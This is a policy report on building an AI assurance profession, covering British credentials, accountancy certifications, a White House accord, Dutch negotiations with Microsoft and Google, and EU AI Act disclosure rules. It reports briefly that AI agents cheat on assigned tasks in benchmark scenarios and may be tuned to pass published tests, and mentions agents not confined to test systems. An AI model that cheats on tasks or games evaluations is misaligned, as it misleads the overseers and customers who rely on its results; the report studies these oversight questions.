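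Deployers can still learn from the mistake in the setup. Many now let AI agents run software and use company accounts, and any of them could wrongly believe that an agent is confined to a test system. Checking what the agent can reach is dull work that someone has to repeat whenever the network changes, which favours permanent staff over a one-off review before launch.

So far, the pressure for assurance has mostly been on AI developers. Casovan mentions calls to place auditors inside the leading AI laboratories, and legislation that provides for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and thinks these have made assurance a much more popular subject than it was a few months ago. But Casovan objects that the laboratories should not be the only ones to decide how AI develops, since the people who buy and use it also have a crucial role. That objection is fair, because an auditor inside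 a laboratory won't know that a bank's assistant is misquoting the bank's fees.

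## Who is building credentials for AI assurance

A bank that wants to hire someone to find errors like these has no widely accepted qualification to ask for. The British government is trying to create one, while associations of privacy professionals, IT auditors and accountants are adding AI to the qualifications and services they already sell. Most of this work will help outside assurance firms more than a deployer's own staff.

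### Why Britain started with people

The UK government published its AI assurance roadmap in September 2025, largely for economic reasons. It estimated that the sector employed about 12,500 people in Britain and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But buyers had no good way to tell a competent assurance firm from a poor one. Certificates for individuals existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. The government also cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could do harm.

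It considered three remedies:

1. Certify or register individual practitioners.
2. Certify the procedures that assurance firms use, such as a bias audit.
3. Accredit the firms themselves.

The UK government decided to start with credentials for individuals, rather than for procedures or firms. Certifying procedures looked slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under one international scheme took an average of six months to a year, and the cost kept many firms out. Assurance firms also combine procedures differently for each client, and a certificate might suggest that experts agree on best practice when they don't. Accrediting firms was difficult for a similar reason, because UKAS needs a standard to judge a firm against and there were few suitable ones.

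The lack of agreed methods also makes it hard to certify people, because examiners need to know the right answers. The government partly accepted this and thought it premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps for AI auditors first.

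One model for the British plan was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for security staff. But by the time the Council started work in 2021, 26 years had passed since Citicorp appointed Steve Katz, and there were already plenty of security jobs. Wilensky's typical sequence ends with a formal code of ethics, but the British plan puts one near the beginning. Privacy professionals also organised early, but the GDPR later created much of the demand for them, and Britain has no comparable law for AI assurance.

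### A consortium with a one-year term

The UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium on 9 June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members are UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK runs an industry advisory group. No bank, hospital or other organisation that mainly uses AI is a founding member, though some may be advisers or observers.

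The consortium has five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Workstream | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what AI assurance professionals should know and be able to do |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration |
| Access to information | A statement of what assurers need to see for different kinds of work |
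| Data standards | Advice on which standards to adopt and how to fit in with other countries |
| Building the profession | Advice on growth and on the route to formal recognition |

A register would let the profession strike off bad practitioners, something New York's bias auditors could not do. But if registration is voluntary, someone who is struck off can keep working, so the penalty matters only if employers and clients check the register.

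The work on information could be the most useful part for deployers, although the government designed it to establish what an assurance firm needs from its client, not what a model developer should tell a bank. A bank's staff could still copy the resulting list into a supplier contract, where it would carry more weight than a list they had written themselves.

BCS otherwise leaves open what it will offer in-house staff. Like the IAPP, it notes that several departments often share assurance work. It expects more organisations to designate specific roles, whether they use their own staff, outside firms or both. The fifth workstream is supposed to consider how in-house and outside assurance should fit together, but BCS doesn't promise a separate qualification for in-house staff.

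Nobody knows how large a market the profession would serve. In its launch announcement, BCS repeats a government estimate that the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, more than eighteen times its 2024 size. In the same announcement, techUK's director of technology says it could grow six-fold over the next decade. Both figures assume that barriers to growth come down. The IAPP's experience with data protection officers suggests that neither is reliable enough to plan a career around.

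### The consortium after the change of government

In July, six weeks after the launch, a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had convened the consortium, and divided its AI work among several other departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The business department took over AI adoption, and a new unit at the centre of government took over the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. It is unclear which of them is now responsible for the consortium.

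The consortium seems to have survived. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched it, kept responsibility for AI and now attends cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). On 24 September Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, told a conference in Edinburgh that BCS was leading the consortium and helping to build the foundations of an "emerging profession". The consortium doesn't appear to have published a draft code or skills framework yet, and its initial term ends in June 2027.

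Logan also said that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI (O'Sullivan, 2026: *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). This is better evidence of demand than the ten letters from licensing boards that preceded the software engineering exam, because it comes from people who might enrol. But it doesn't show that employers would prefer candidates with the certificate, and BCS has a commercial interest in reporting demand because it sells certificates.

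The government's emphasis may be changing too. Its roadmap presented assurance mainly as a growing industry. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called public safety a "non-negotiable priority" and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. A minister who draws that lesson might prefer government inspectors to a voluntary profession. Inspectors would also give deployers a reason to hire assurance staff, as bank examiners gave banks a reason to hire model validators.

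*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes using the government's purchasing power. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that assure AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. This would revive the idea of approving firms, which the government had postponed, but with the government as a large customer. It might do more for the profession than a code of ethics, because a firm that needs approval to win contracts has a reason to employ qualified people. It would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

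### What practitioners think of certificates

The Ada Lovelace Institute had already studied the problem with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group. For *Going pro?*, published in July 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people with experience of outside assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. The sample is small and covers people who sell assurance better than those who do it inside a bank or hospital.

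The interviewees agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They doubted that one person would have deep expertise in all three, so they recommended teams. That is sensible advice for an assurance firm, but most deployers would struggle to afford a team. Three people on the median salary that the IAPP found for AI governance specialists would cost about $455,000 a year, which is several times the size of most governance budgets in its earlier survey.

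Interviewees agreed less about who should issue certificates. Many suggested that their own organisation was best placed to do it, and some said the same about writing standards. But most thought that a government or a national accreditation scheme should back whoever was chosen.

They also worried that certificates would quickly become outdated. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Changes in the law can also make certificates outdated. Groves and colleagues wondered whether a certificate for checking compliance with Colorado's AI law might later be recognised in Europe. Ten months later, Colorado dropped most of the duties the certificate would have covered.

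Employers may come to treat a certificate as a sign of inexperience if only newcomers take the exam, since people already known for good work don't need one. The CISSP in information security avoided this partly because it requires several years of relevant work, and probably also because experienced people like Katz took it early on.

Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, and one interviewee suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced staff. Separate tracks and levels would make a certificate more informative, but they would also make the system harder for employers to understand, and a small deployer may not know which track it needs.

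### Certificates for people and standards for organisations

Employers who look for an AI credential today will mostly find two certificates for people and a standard for organisations. A fourth document, which sets rules for the firms that certify organisations, is easy to confuse with these.

| Credential or standard | Applies to | What it covers | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from the IAPP | A person | AI law, risk, and the governance of AI development and use | Privacy, legal and compliance staff |
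| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), from ISACA | A person | AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | Experienced auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Whether it has a proper system for managing AI | Developers and deployers that want to reassure customers |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification firm | Whether it is fit to certify others against ISO/IEC 42001 | Firms that sell certification |

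Anyone can sit the AIGP exam, even with no experience of AI. ISACA expects candidates for its certificate to already hold an established audit or accounting qualification, so it is less likely to become an entry-level credential. Good figures on how many people hold either one are hard to find.

Both exams are multiple choice, so they can show whether a candidate knows what a bias test is but not whether they can design a good one. A bank could learn more by giving applicants its table of fees and 50 of its AI assistant's answers, and asking them which errors matter and what they would test next.

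In research for its roadmap, the UK government similarly found that the IAPP's certificate and courses in neighbouring fields may teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but that there was no clear route into the job. Assurance firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use. This favours people who already work for such a firm, and a deployer hiring its first auditor has nobody to train them.

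ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have policies for AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep reviewing how well its arrangements work. A certification firm audits the organisation against the standard, and an accreditation body checks the certification firm. Accounting firms are already entering this market. In July 2026 the American firm Aprio gained accreditation to certify organisations against the standard, according to O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

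Several people interviewed for *Going pro?* thought the standard gave customers too little information, because it often covers whether a process exists but not how good it is. One complained that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount, and that the standard wasn't useful "if I could build a Walmart between the two". For example, a bank could have a documented testing process whether it tested its assistant on 10 questions or 10,000.

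This matters more because many people misunderstand AI certification. Groves and colleagues cite a UK poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who believe that are unlikely to notice that a certificate describes a company's management rather than its product.

### The accountants' offer

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced an AI assurance service in partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The service combines a SOC 2 examination of the supplier's controls with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents that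 are repeated every quarter.

This partly closes the gap that a SOC 2 report leaves when the product is an AI model, and quarterly tests are a big improvement on New York's annual bias audits. But an AI product can change overnight, and the next test may be three months away. Suppose a supplier switches to a new model the day after a test, and a bank's assistant starts to misquote fees in 12 of every 1,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, it would give about 1,080 customers a wrong answer before the next test. The bank's own staff could catch the error on the first day if somebody told them about the switch or if they tested the assistant daily.

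AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and an insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has a good reason to want demanding tests. Safety engineering offers a precedent, since inspectors working for insurers were the first to organise in that field. But AIUC also has a reason not to make its tests too hard, because it would sell few certificates if few suppliers could pass.

The market is developing quickly. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in early November that it had become an accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Two weeks later BlackLine, which sells finance software, said it was the first company of its kind to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026). Because BlackLine is a supplier, the certificate mainly helps it sell, and its customers still have to judge whether the tests covered their intended uses.

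The AICPA is also consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). On 2 December, the AICPA and CIMA, a body for management accountants, appointed Amy Pawlicki to coordinate their work on AI (O'Bannon, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*, 2026).

Accountants have a head start over everyone else who wants this work. They already have licences, independence rules and a disciplinary system, all of which the British consortium would have to build. Their customers are also used to asking for SOC 2 reports. If the offer succeeds, checking AI suppliers could become a speciality within accounting before a separate profession forms, the kind of outcome Abbott's theory would predict. One person interviewed for *Going pro?* thought something like this had already happened under the EU's Digital Services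 Act, where the audit requirements were so demanding that the work went mainly to the four largest accounting firms.

An accounting licence is not evidence that someone can test an AI agent. Accountants will have to hire or train people who can, and those people may eventually want their own credential.

### An accord that doesn't say who qualifies

The largest AI developers have promised to use outside auditors as well. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

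1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved.

This structure is good in principle because it gives auditors a route to the board, which many data protection officers lack in practice, and separates the people who run the controls from those who check them. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

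It also doesn't say who may act as the auditor, what independence means or how to deal with conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design the controls, agree on a narrow set of tests and publish a favourable result. Another could pay for a much tougher examination, and both would have kept their promise. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent reviews of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules. But New York's bias audits support her case, because the law there required auditors to be independent but didn't require them to be competent, and some of the audits were poor.

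Even with better rules, the accord would not create many jobs, because six companies need only a handful of auditors and the accord places no duty on the organisations that rent their models. Those organisations might still benefit if they could read the auditors' findings. But as Mascellino describes the accord, the reports go to a committee of the developer's own board, so a bank that rents a model would probably have to negotiate for a copy.

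### Outside firms or in-house staff

The case for outside firms is strongest where every customer needs the same thing tested. If 500 hospitals buy the same note-taking tool, it would be wasteful for each to test how well it understands common accents. One firm could test this properly and share the results with all of them. A consultant interviewed for *Going pro?* described asking a small supplier to get certified. The consultant said this was hard work for the supplier but then allowed it to work with many of the consultancy's competitors too.

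Outside firms can also assemble the team of specialists that most deployers can't afford, and a developer may trust them with information it would not give to thousands of customers. Their staff can criticise a client's product without risking their jobs, but the firm risks losing the client. A firm with one very large client may find it harder to deliver bad news than an employee legally protected from dismissal would.

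In-house staff are better than outside testers at judging a particular use of AI. An outside tester could find that an assistant answers 99% of banking questions correctly without knowing that most of the errors concern early repayment, or that this bank's customers mostly ask about that. In-house staff can also test every new version and see customers' complaints. If they have the authority, they can stop a launch immediately, whereas an outside firm can normally only refuse to issue its certificate.

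Groves and colleagues expect internal and external audits to work together, and one of their interviewees suggested an internal technical audit followed by an external check against the relevant rules. For a purchased system, it often makes more sense to start with the external audit report provided by the supplier and then have the deployer's staff test whatever it left out.

In-house staff therefore need to be good at reading other people's reports. Given an AIUC-1 certificate, they should ask which model version the assessor tested, on which tasks and in which languages, and whether the agent had the same account access it will have at their bank. A useful exam would give candidates an hour to find the omissions in a real report. Someone who has spent years reviewing suppliers for a security or privacy team might do well at this without any AI certificate, and deployers will probably fill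 many of their first assurance posts with such people.

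## How customers have changed what technology suppliers do: the Dutch government and Microsoft

Most customers have to accept the terms a large software company offers, but the Dutch government got better ones. In 2018 it hired consultants to test Microsoft Office, learned that the software was collecting data about civil servants without telling them, and negotiated changes that Microsoft later offered to business customers worldwide. Dutch public bodies have since used the same method on Google and on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. These cases are probably the best evidence so far of what a deployer's staff could get from a model developer.

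### What Office sent to Microsoft

The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security has an office called SLM Rijk that manages central government's dealings with its biggest software suppliers. In 2018 it negotiated with Microsoft over software for about 300,000 workstations, including those of the ministries, the police, the courts and the tax authority. It hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft Office.

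The consultants looked at telemetry, the data a program sends back to its maker about how people use it. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise*, published that November, reports that Office could send 23,000 to 25,000 types of event to Microsoft, where 20 to 30 teams of engineers worked with them. One type recorded that someone had pressed the backspace key several times in a row. Another included the sentences around a word the user had looked up in the online spelling checker. Customers could not switch off the collection, and they could not read the data because Microsoft had encoded it. Microsoft's engineers could add new types of event at any time.

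This also created a legal problem. Under the GDPR, a "processor" handles personal data only on a customer's instructions, while a "controller" decides why and how to use it. Microsoft called itself a processor for most of Office, but it used the telemetry for seven purposes of its own choosing and any others it considered compatible with them. The consultants concluded that Microsoft was a controller and identified eight high risks to the people whose data it collected.

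Customers could do little about this by themselves. The consultants advised measures such as periodically deleting some VIP users' accounts and creating new ones, so that Microsoft would erase those users' history, but admitted that such measures were not always realistic.

### The new contract

SLM Rijk and Microsoft finished negotiating in May 2019. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) describes the results for the version of Office that users install on their computers.

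| Problem in 2018 | Position by July 2019 |
|---|---|
| Customers could not see what Microsoft collected | Microsoft published documentation and a tool for viewing the data |
| They could not reduce the collection | Administrators could choose between three levels |
| Microsoft used the data for eight broad purposes | The contract allowed three: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date and keeping it secure |
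| Microsoft decided how to use data from the spelling checker and similar tools | It became a processor for the most common tools, and administrators could disable the rest |
| The government could not check Microsoft's conduct | It gained audit rights and promised a yearly independent audit |

The consultants tested the software again and found no remaining high risks in this version if administrators used the recommended settings. But they also found problems that a questionnaire would probably have missed. Microsoft had said that its lowest telemetry setting would stop the installed software from sending data about its use, but the traffic looked much the same as at the next level up. At least three of Microsoft's iPhone apps were sending data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. The new terms did not cover the mobile apps, so SLM Rijk advised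 civil servants not to use those apps for the time being.

In November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would offer the terms to all its commercial customers, large and small. Microsoft's *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* (2019) credits the Dutch ministry. Microsoft remained the controller for some tasks, such as financial reporting and fighting cyberattacks, and adapted a few clauses specific to the Dutch. A small company in another country still got most of the benefit without testing or negotiating anything.

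### Google and the start of the school year

The Dutch had more difficulty with Google. A DPIA of its office software, completed for two universities in June 2020, found ten high risks. By March 2021, negotiations had dealt with only two of them. The justice minister then told parliament that central government staff would no longer use the software, according to DutchNews.nl's *Google's schools software misses privacy safeguards, Dutch ministers say* (2021).

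Two cooperatives that buy technology for Dutch education, SURF and SIVON, asked the national privacy regulator for advice. On 31 May 2021 the regulator warned schools and told the education ministers that schools should stop using Google's software before the new school year unless Google solved the problems. About half of Dutch primary schools used the software. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) reports that by 9 August Google had agreed to deal with the other eight risks. Google had been able to use data about pupils' activity for 17 purposes, which it could change at any time. It cut these to three fixed purposes.

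The threat was risky for the schools too, because they would have had to replace their software over the summer holiday. But Google conceded far more in the ten weeks after the regulator's warning than in the months before it. A year later, it announced similar commitments for its cloud customers generally. *Introducing new commitments on the processing of service data* (Crandall, 2022) attributes them to Google's work with the Dutch government.

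The consultants later checked whether Google had kept its promises to central government. Nas and Terra (2024), in *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, report that all nine high risks in the government's version had gone or become low. They had also found five new practices that might create high risks. One was a writing aid based on machine learning. Google had not made clear whether the contract covered it, but later confirmed that it did. Another was a survey about personalised advertising, shown to new users when they opened an account. Google took no action on surveys, so the government had to tell its staff not to answer them.

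### Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot drafts text, summarises meetings and answers questions using an organisation's own files and emails. SURF and SLM Rijk published a DPIA of it in December 2024. SURF's team for this work had started in January 2024 with ten employees. Meulenkamp and Kappetijn (2025) compare that number with Microsoft's 221,000 in their conference presentation *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*. SURF's more than 120 members decide together which products the team assesses, and SURF always publishes the results.

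The assessment found four high risks, mostly because Microsoft was not open enough about what it did with personal data. The fourth was that users would trust false statements Copilot made about people. SURF told universities and schools not to use Copilot for the time being, but said it would withdraw this advice if Microsoft dealt with the four risks, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) told government bodies that they could not yet use Copilot lawfully, though small, well-supervised pilots could continue. Microsoft had made no concrete commitments at that point.

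Microsoft made some changes within months. In *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz gives Microsoft's view that it had addressed all four concerns before a target date of 4 April 2025, in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers. SURF was less satisfied. After new tests, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) reported two medium risks and nine low ones, and SURF allowed limited use with many precautions. The medium risks were false personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's 18-month retention of data about Copilot's use. Both remained in May 2026, according to Microsoft's own account, *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026).

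The customers achieved least on accuracy, the part of this case that most resembles AI assurance. Their testers had caught clear errors. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that in one test Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, and every one cited the same document. Microsoft promised changes to the screen that would encourage users to check the answers. It also pointed to its new ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which does not measure how often Copilot is wrong. Microsoft could change a contract or publish a document within months, but it may not have known how to stop a language model from making things up.

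SLM Rijk had also begun to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped because the standard method did not suit an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

### Why the suppliers gave way

Testing let the Dutch government tell Microsoft which app was sending data to which kind of company, and those facts were hard to dismiss. By contrast, Patrick Opet's letter to JPMorganChase's suppliers named no supplier's product, so each supplier could assume it meant somebody else.

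Buying together made the testing affordable. A single school could not have paid for it, or for following suppliers' changes to their terms and products. The ministry's top official, Siebe Riedstra, complained that following these changes cost "millions of euros a year", according to Privacy Company's *The Hague Forum for Cloud Contracting*. He argued that customers should impose their own terms collectively.

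Publication let other customers use the findings and put the supplier's reputation at stake. It can also benefit a supplier. Kimmijser now advertises Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. Even with publication, customers still duplicate some of the work. The Danish government agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It produced their own 245-page assessment of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), partly because the GDPR makes each organisation responsible for its own use of data.

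The regulator probably mattered most. Google's sudden change of mind is the clearest sign, although the government's decision to stop using the software may have contributed. Microsoft also had reason to take the law seriously, because the same regulator had found in 2017 that home and small-business versions of Windows 10 broke it. The Copilot talks produced changes without a similar public ultimatum, but by then Microsoft knew how effective such an ultimatum could be.

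Contract negotiators did this work with hired testers, and later a small specialist team at a cooperative did it. An AI deployer that wants to influence its suppliers may need the same mix of skills more than it needs another compliance officer.

### What the EU AI Act makes suppliers disclose

A European bank that wants to question a model developer can rely on the AI Act as well as the GDPR. Three articles of the AI Act require companies to pass information along the supply chain.

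| Article | Who informs whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | The model developer informs regulators, on request | How it trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluations |
| 53 | The model developer informs companies that build on the model | Enough to understand what the model can and cannot do, including a minimum list of items |
| 25 | Suppliers of components inform the company that builds a high-risk system | The information, technical access and help that the builder needs, under a written agreement |
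| 13 | The provider of a high-risk system informs deployers | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |

Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but the duties for most high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

Information is first lost at the developer. Regulators can ask for the results of the model's evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The minimum information that developers must give companies building on the model, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, includes its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, input format and the origin of its training data, but not its evaluation results. A builder could argue that it needs those results to understand the model's limitations, and the developer could argue that a general description is enough. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that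 developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the EU classes the model as a systemic risk.

Some information also fails to reach the bank because the builder, a software company, doesn't have it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, to turn the act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions that the builder of a hiring tool should be able to answer. One question is whether the builder has analysed the risk that the model's developer will update the model outside the builder's control. The builder is legally responsible for the finished tool, but it may depend on the model's developer for evidence that the tool complies.

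Longer supply chains make this worse. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) show with theory and experiments that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as more components contribute to them. They also point out that a company may be unable to undo a change made further up the chain, and can then only switch suppliers.

Two banks with the same assistant can also have different rights to information under the act. A bank that builds the assistant on a rented model would probably count as a builder, so the model's developer would owe it the information in Article 53. A bank that buys the finished assistant from a software company has no direct right to that information. Article 13 doesn't entitle it to any either if the assistant only answers questions about fees, because that is not a high-risk use.

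A contract can fill some of these gaps. A bank could ask for 30 days' notice before the model changes, continued access to the old version while it tests the new one, and results from the developer's own tests on financial questions. It could also ask to hear about serious errors that other customers have reported, since these articles contain no equivalent of aviation's airworthiness directives.

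### How much one customer is worth

Whether a developer agrees to such terms depends partly on what it would lose by refusing. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $68 billion a year, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A customer that spends $100 million a year supplies about 0.15% of that revenue, and fifty such customers together supply $5 billion, or about 7%.

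No company wants to lose 7% of its revenue, but these customers' shares shrink quickly when a developer is growing. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third. Another rise of that size would bring annual revenue to about $100 billion and reduce the fifty customers' share to 5%, unless they also spent more. The customers would also be hard to organise. Fifty banks that threatened to leave together would need advice on competition law, and each would be tempted to stay and let the others do the bargaining.

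The Dutch government's share of Microsoft's revenue was probably no bigger than the single customer's. If it paid $400 a year (an invented price) for each of its 300,000 workstations, that would be $120 million, or about 0.1% of the roughly $126 billion in revenue that Microsoft reported for its 2019 financial year. A customer of that size could not have put much pressure on Microsoft just by leaving. But if Office broke the GDPR when the Dutch government used it, it presumably did so for every other European customer too, so the finding threatened a much larger part of Microsoft's business.

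A bank should therefore look for faults that also affect other customers and that a regulator cares about. If its tests showed that a model gives worse answers about loans to people who write in imperfect English, every bank using the model would have a legal problem, and the developer would have to take them all seriously. Even a bigger customer would get much less attention if it complained only that the model is sometimes wrong.

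### Tests, rankings and switching

Customers can also evaluate models without the developer's cooperation. They can test a model on their own questions, and a group of banks could share the cost of writing the questions. They can also use public comparisons such as the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%.

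The gap between the two Google models shows that a buyer can't rely on the developer's name. A ranking like this also puts pressure on every developer at once, without any customer having to negotiate. But a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may still misquote a bank's fees, and developers may learn to do well on the published scenarios without improving elsewhere. The bank can use the tracker to draw up a shortlist, but then has to test those models itself.

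Those tests can mislead if they use too few questions. Suppose a bank's current model gives 12 wrong answers to 1,000 questions and a rival gives 5. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about one time in nine. If they gave 120 and 50 wrong answers to 10,000 questions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Someone on the staff has to know this before recommending an expensive switch.

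A good set of tests also makes switching easier, because the bank can run it on any rival model in a day or two. Organisations do switch. In 2026 the Dutch benefits agency UWV replaced a chatbot from the French developer Mistral with a version of Copilot, which prompted questions in parliament about its dependence on the new supplier (Tweede Kamer (2026)). A bank's threat to leave is weaker if it has built its software around one model's quirks, or if all the alternatives have the same fault.

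### What customers can't see or have little reason to check

Some of the most serious risks arise before a developer sells a model. The model may behave dangerously during training, or the developer's staff may use a more powerful model that the company never releases. Customers have no access to the training or to the unreleased model. The Dutch government could test Office because it ran on the government's own computers, and the audit rights it won concerned data about its own staff. A bank has no comparable claim to inspect a model that it doesn't use.

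This objection is largely correct, though customers have some indirect influence. If a released model cheats, something probably went wrong in its training, and lost sales give the developer a reason to fix it. Large customers could also refuse to renew a contract until they had read the reports of the outside auditors promised in the White House accord. But they would be relying on the auditors' inspection. Finding out what happens inside a developer is a job for those auditors and for governments.

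The other objection is that deployers protect themselves and not the public. A bank will test whether an assistant misquotes its fees, but it has no financial reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers. Customers may even push for weaker safeguards. In 2025 SURF complained that universities could not switch off or adjust Copilot's filters for harmful content. The complaint was reasonable, because a badly documented filter can leave out information that a researcher needs. But a developer that hears the same request from thousands of customers has a commercial reason to loosen its filters for everyone.

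The Dutch case is a partial answer to this. The people at risk were civil servants, pupils and students, and the GDPR made the organisations that bought the software responsible for what happened to their data, so the buyers had their own reason to protect these people. SURF also exists to serve public education, and says that it considers public values as well as cost when it buys for its members. Most companies that rent AI models have no such mission, so they will mainly look for harms that the law makes them pay for. Those harms are unlikely to include an attack on a hospital that has no connection to the company.

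## What the cases have in common and what they predict for AI deployers

Companies mostly check suppliers for harms that will cost them money. The older occupations also grew largely because neglect became expensive, though different people imposed the cost. In the table, the first six roles lasted and the last three did not become professions.

| Role | Trigger | Source of mandate | First title to first legal duty | Credential | Power to stop | Effect on suppliers |
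|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer | Theft from Citicorp | Employers, then regulators | 7 years in US agencies, 22 in New York finance | CISSP, optional | None by law | More evidence of security, few known redesigns |
| Privacy officer | Public concern in the US, law in Europe | Employers in the US, law in Europe | 4 years in US health care, 0 in Germany | Certificates, optional | None | Better contract terms where buyers acted together |
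| Factory safety engineer | Costlier accidents | Employers in the US, law in Germany | About 60 years, from US title to German law | Optional in the US, minimum qualifications in Germany | A "competent person" has it for some tasks | Little evidence |
| Airline safety director | Regulation | Federal rule | Unclear; required since 1995 | Experience, no licence | Captains and dispatchers have it | One airline's report can lead to a fix for all |
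| Bank model validator | Supervisors' concern about faulty models | Supervisory guidance | Never a law | None required | Expected until 2026 | Some test results, but suppliers could refuse |
| NHS clinical safety officer | Standards for health software | The same standards | 0; the standards date from 2009 | Clinical registration and a short course | Can refuse to support a safety case | Makers must write safety cases, which hospitals often lack |
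| Bias auditor | New York's hiring law | City law | Audits required since 2023, but no post | None | None | Vendors often resisted |
| Licensed software engineer | Request from licensing boards | None | Never | State licence | None | None known |
| Chief digital officer | Online competition | Employers | Never | None | Varied by company | None known |

### What the lasting roles shared

All six lasting roles dealt with a problem that kept coming back. For example, attackers find new ways in, and a credit model that was accurate last year can fail in a recession. A chief digital officer, by contrast, had a job that could be finished.

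Organisations could also face consequences from outside for neglect, through compensation laws for factories and examiners for banks. The clinical safety officer is the weakest of the six on this point, because nobody checks whether hospitals follow the NHS standards. New York's bias auditors had a similar problem. Nobody penalised employers for hiring software engineers without a licence, so the licence had little value even though the work was plentiful.

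The work also needed judgement. When borrowers default more often than a model predicted, a validator has to decide whether the cause is the model or the economy. Bias audits needed less of it, because their main product was a ratio that software could calculate.

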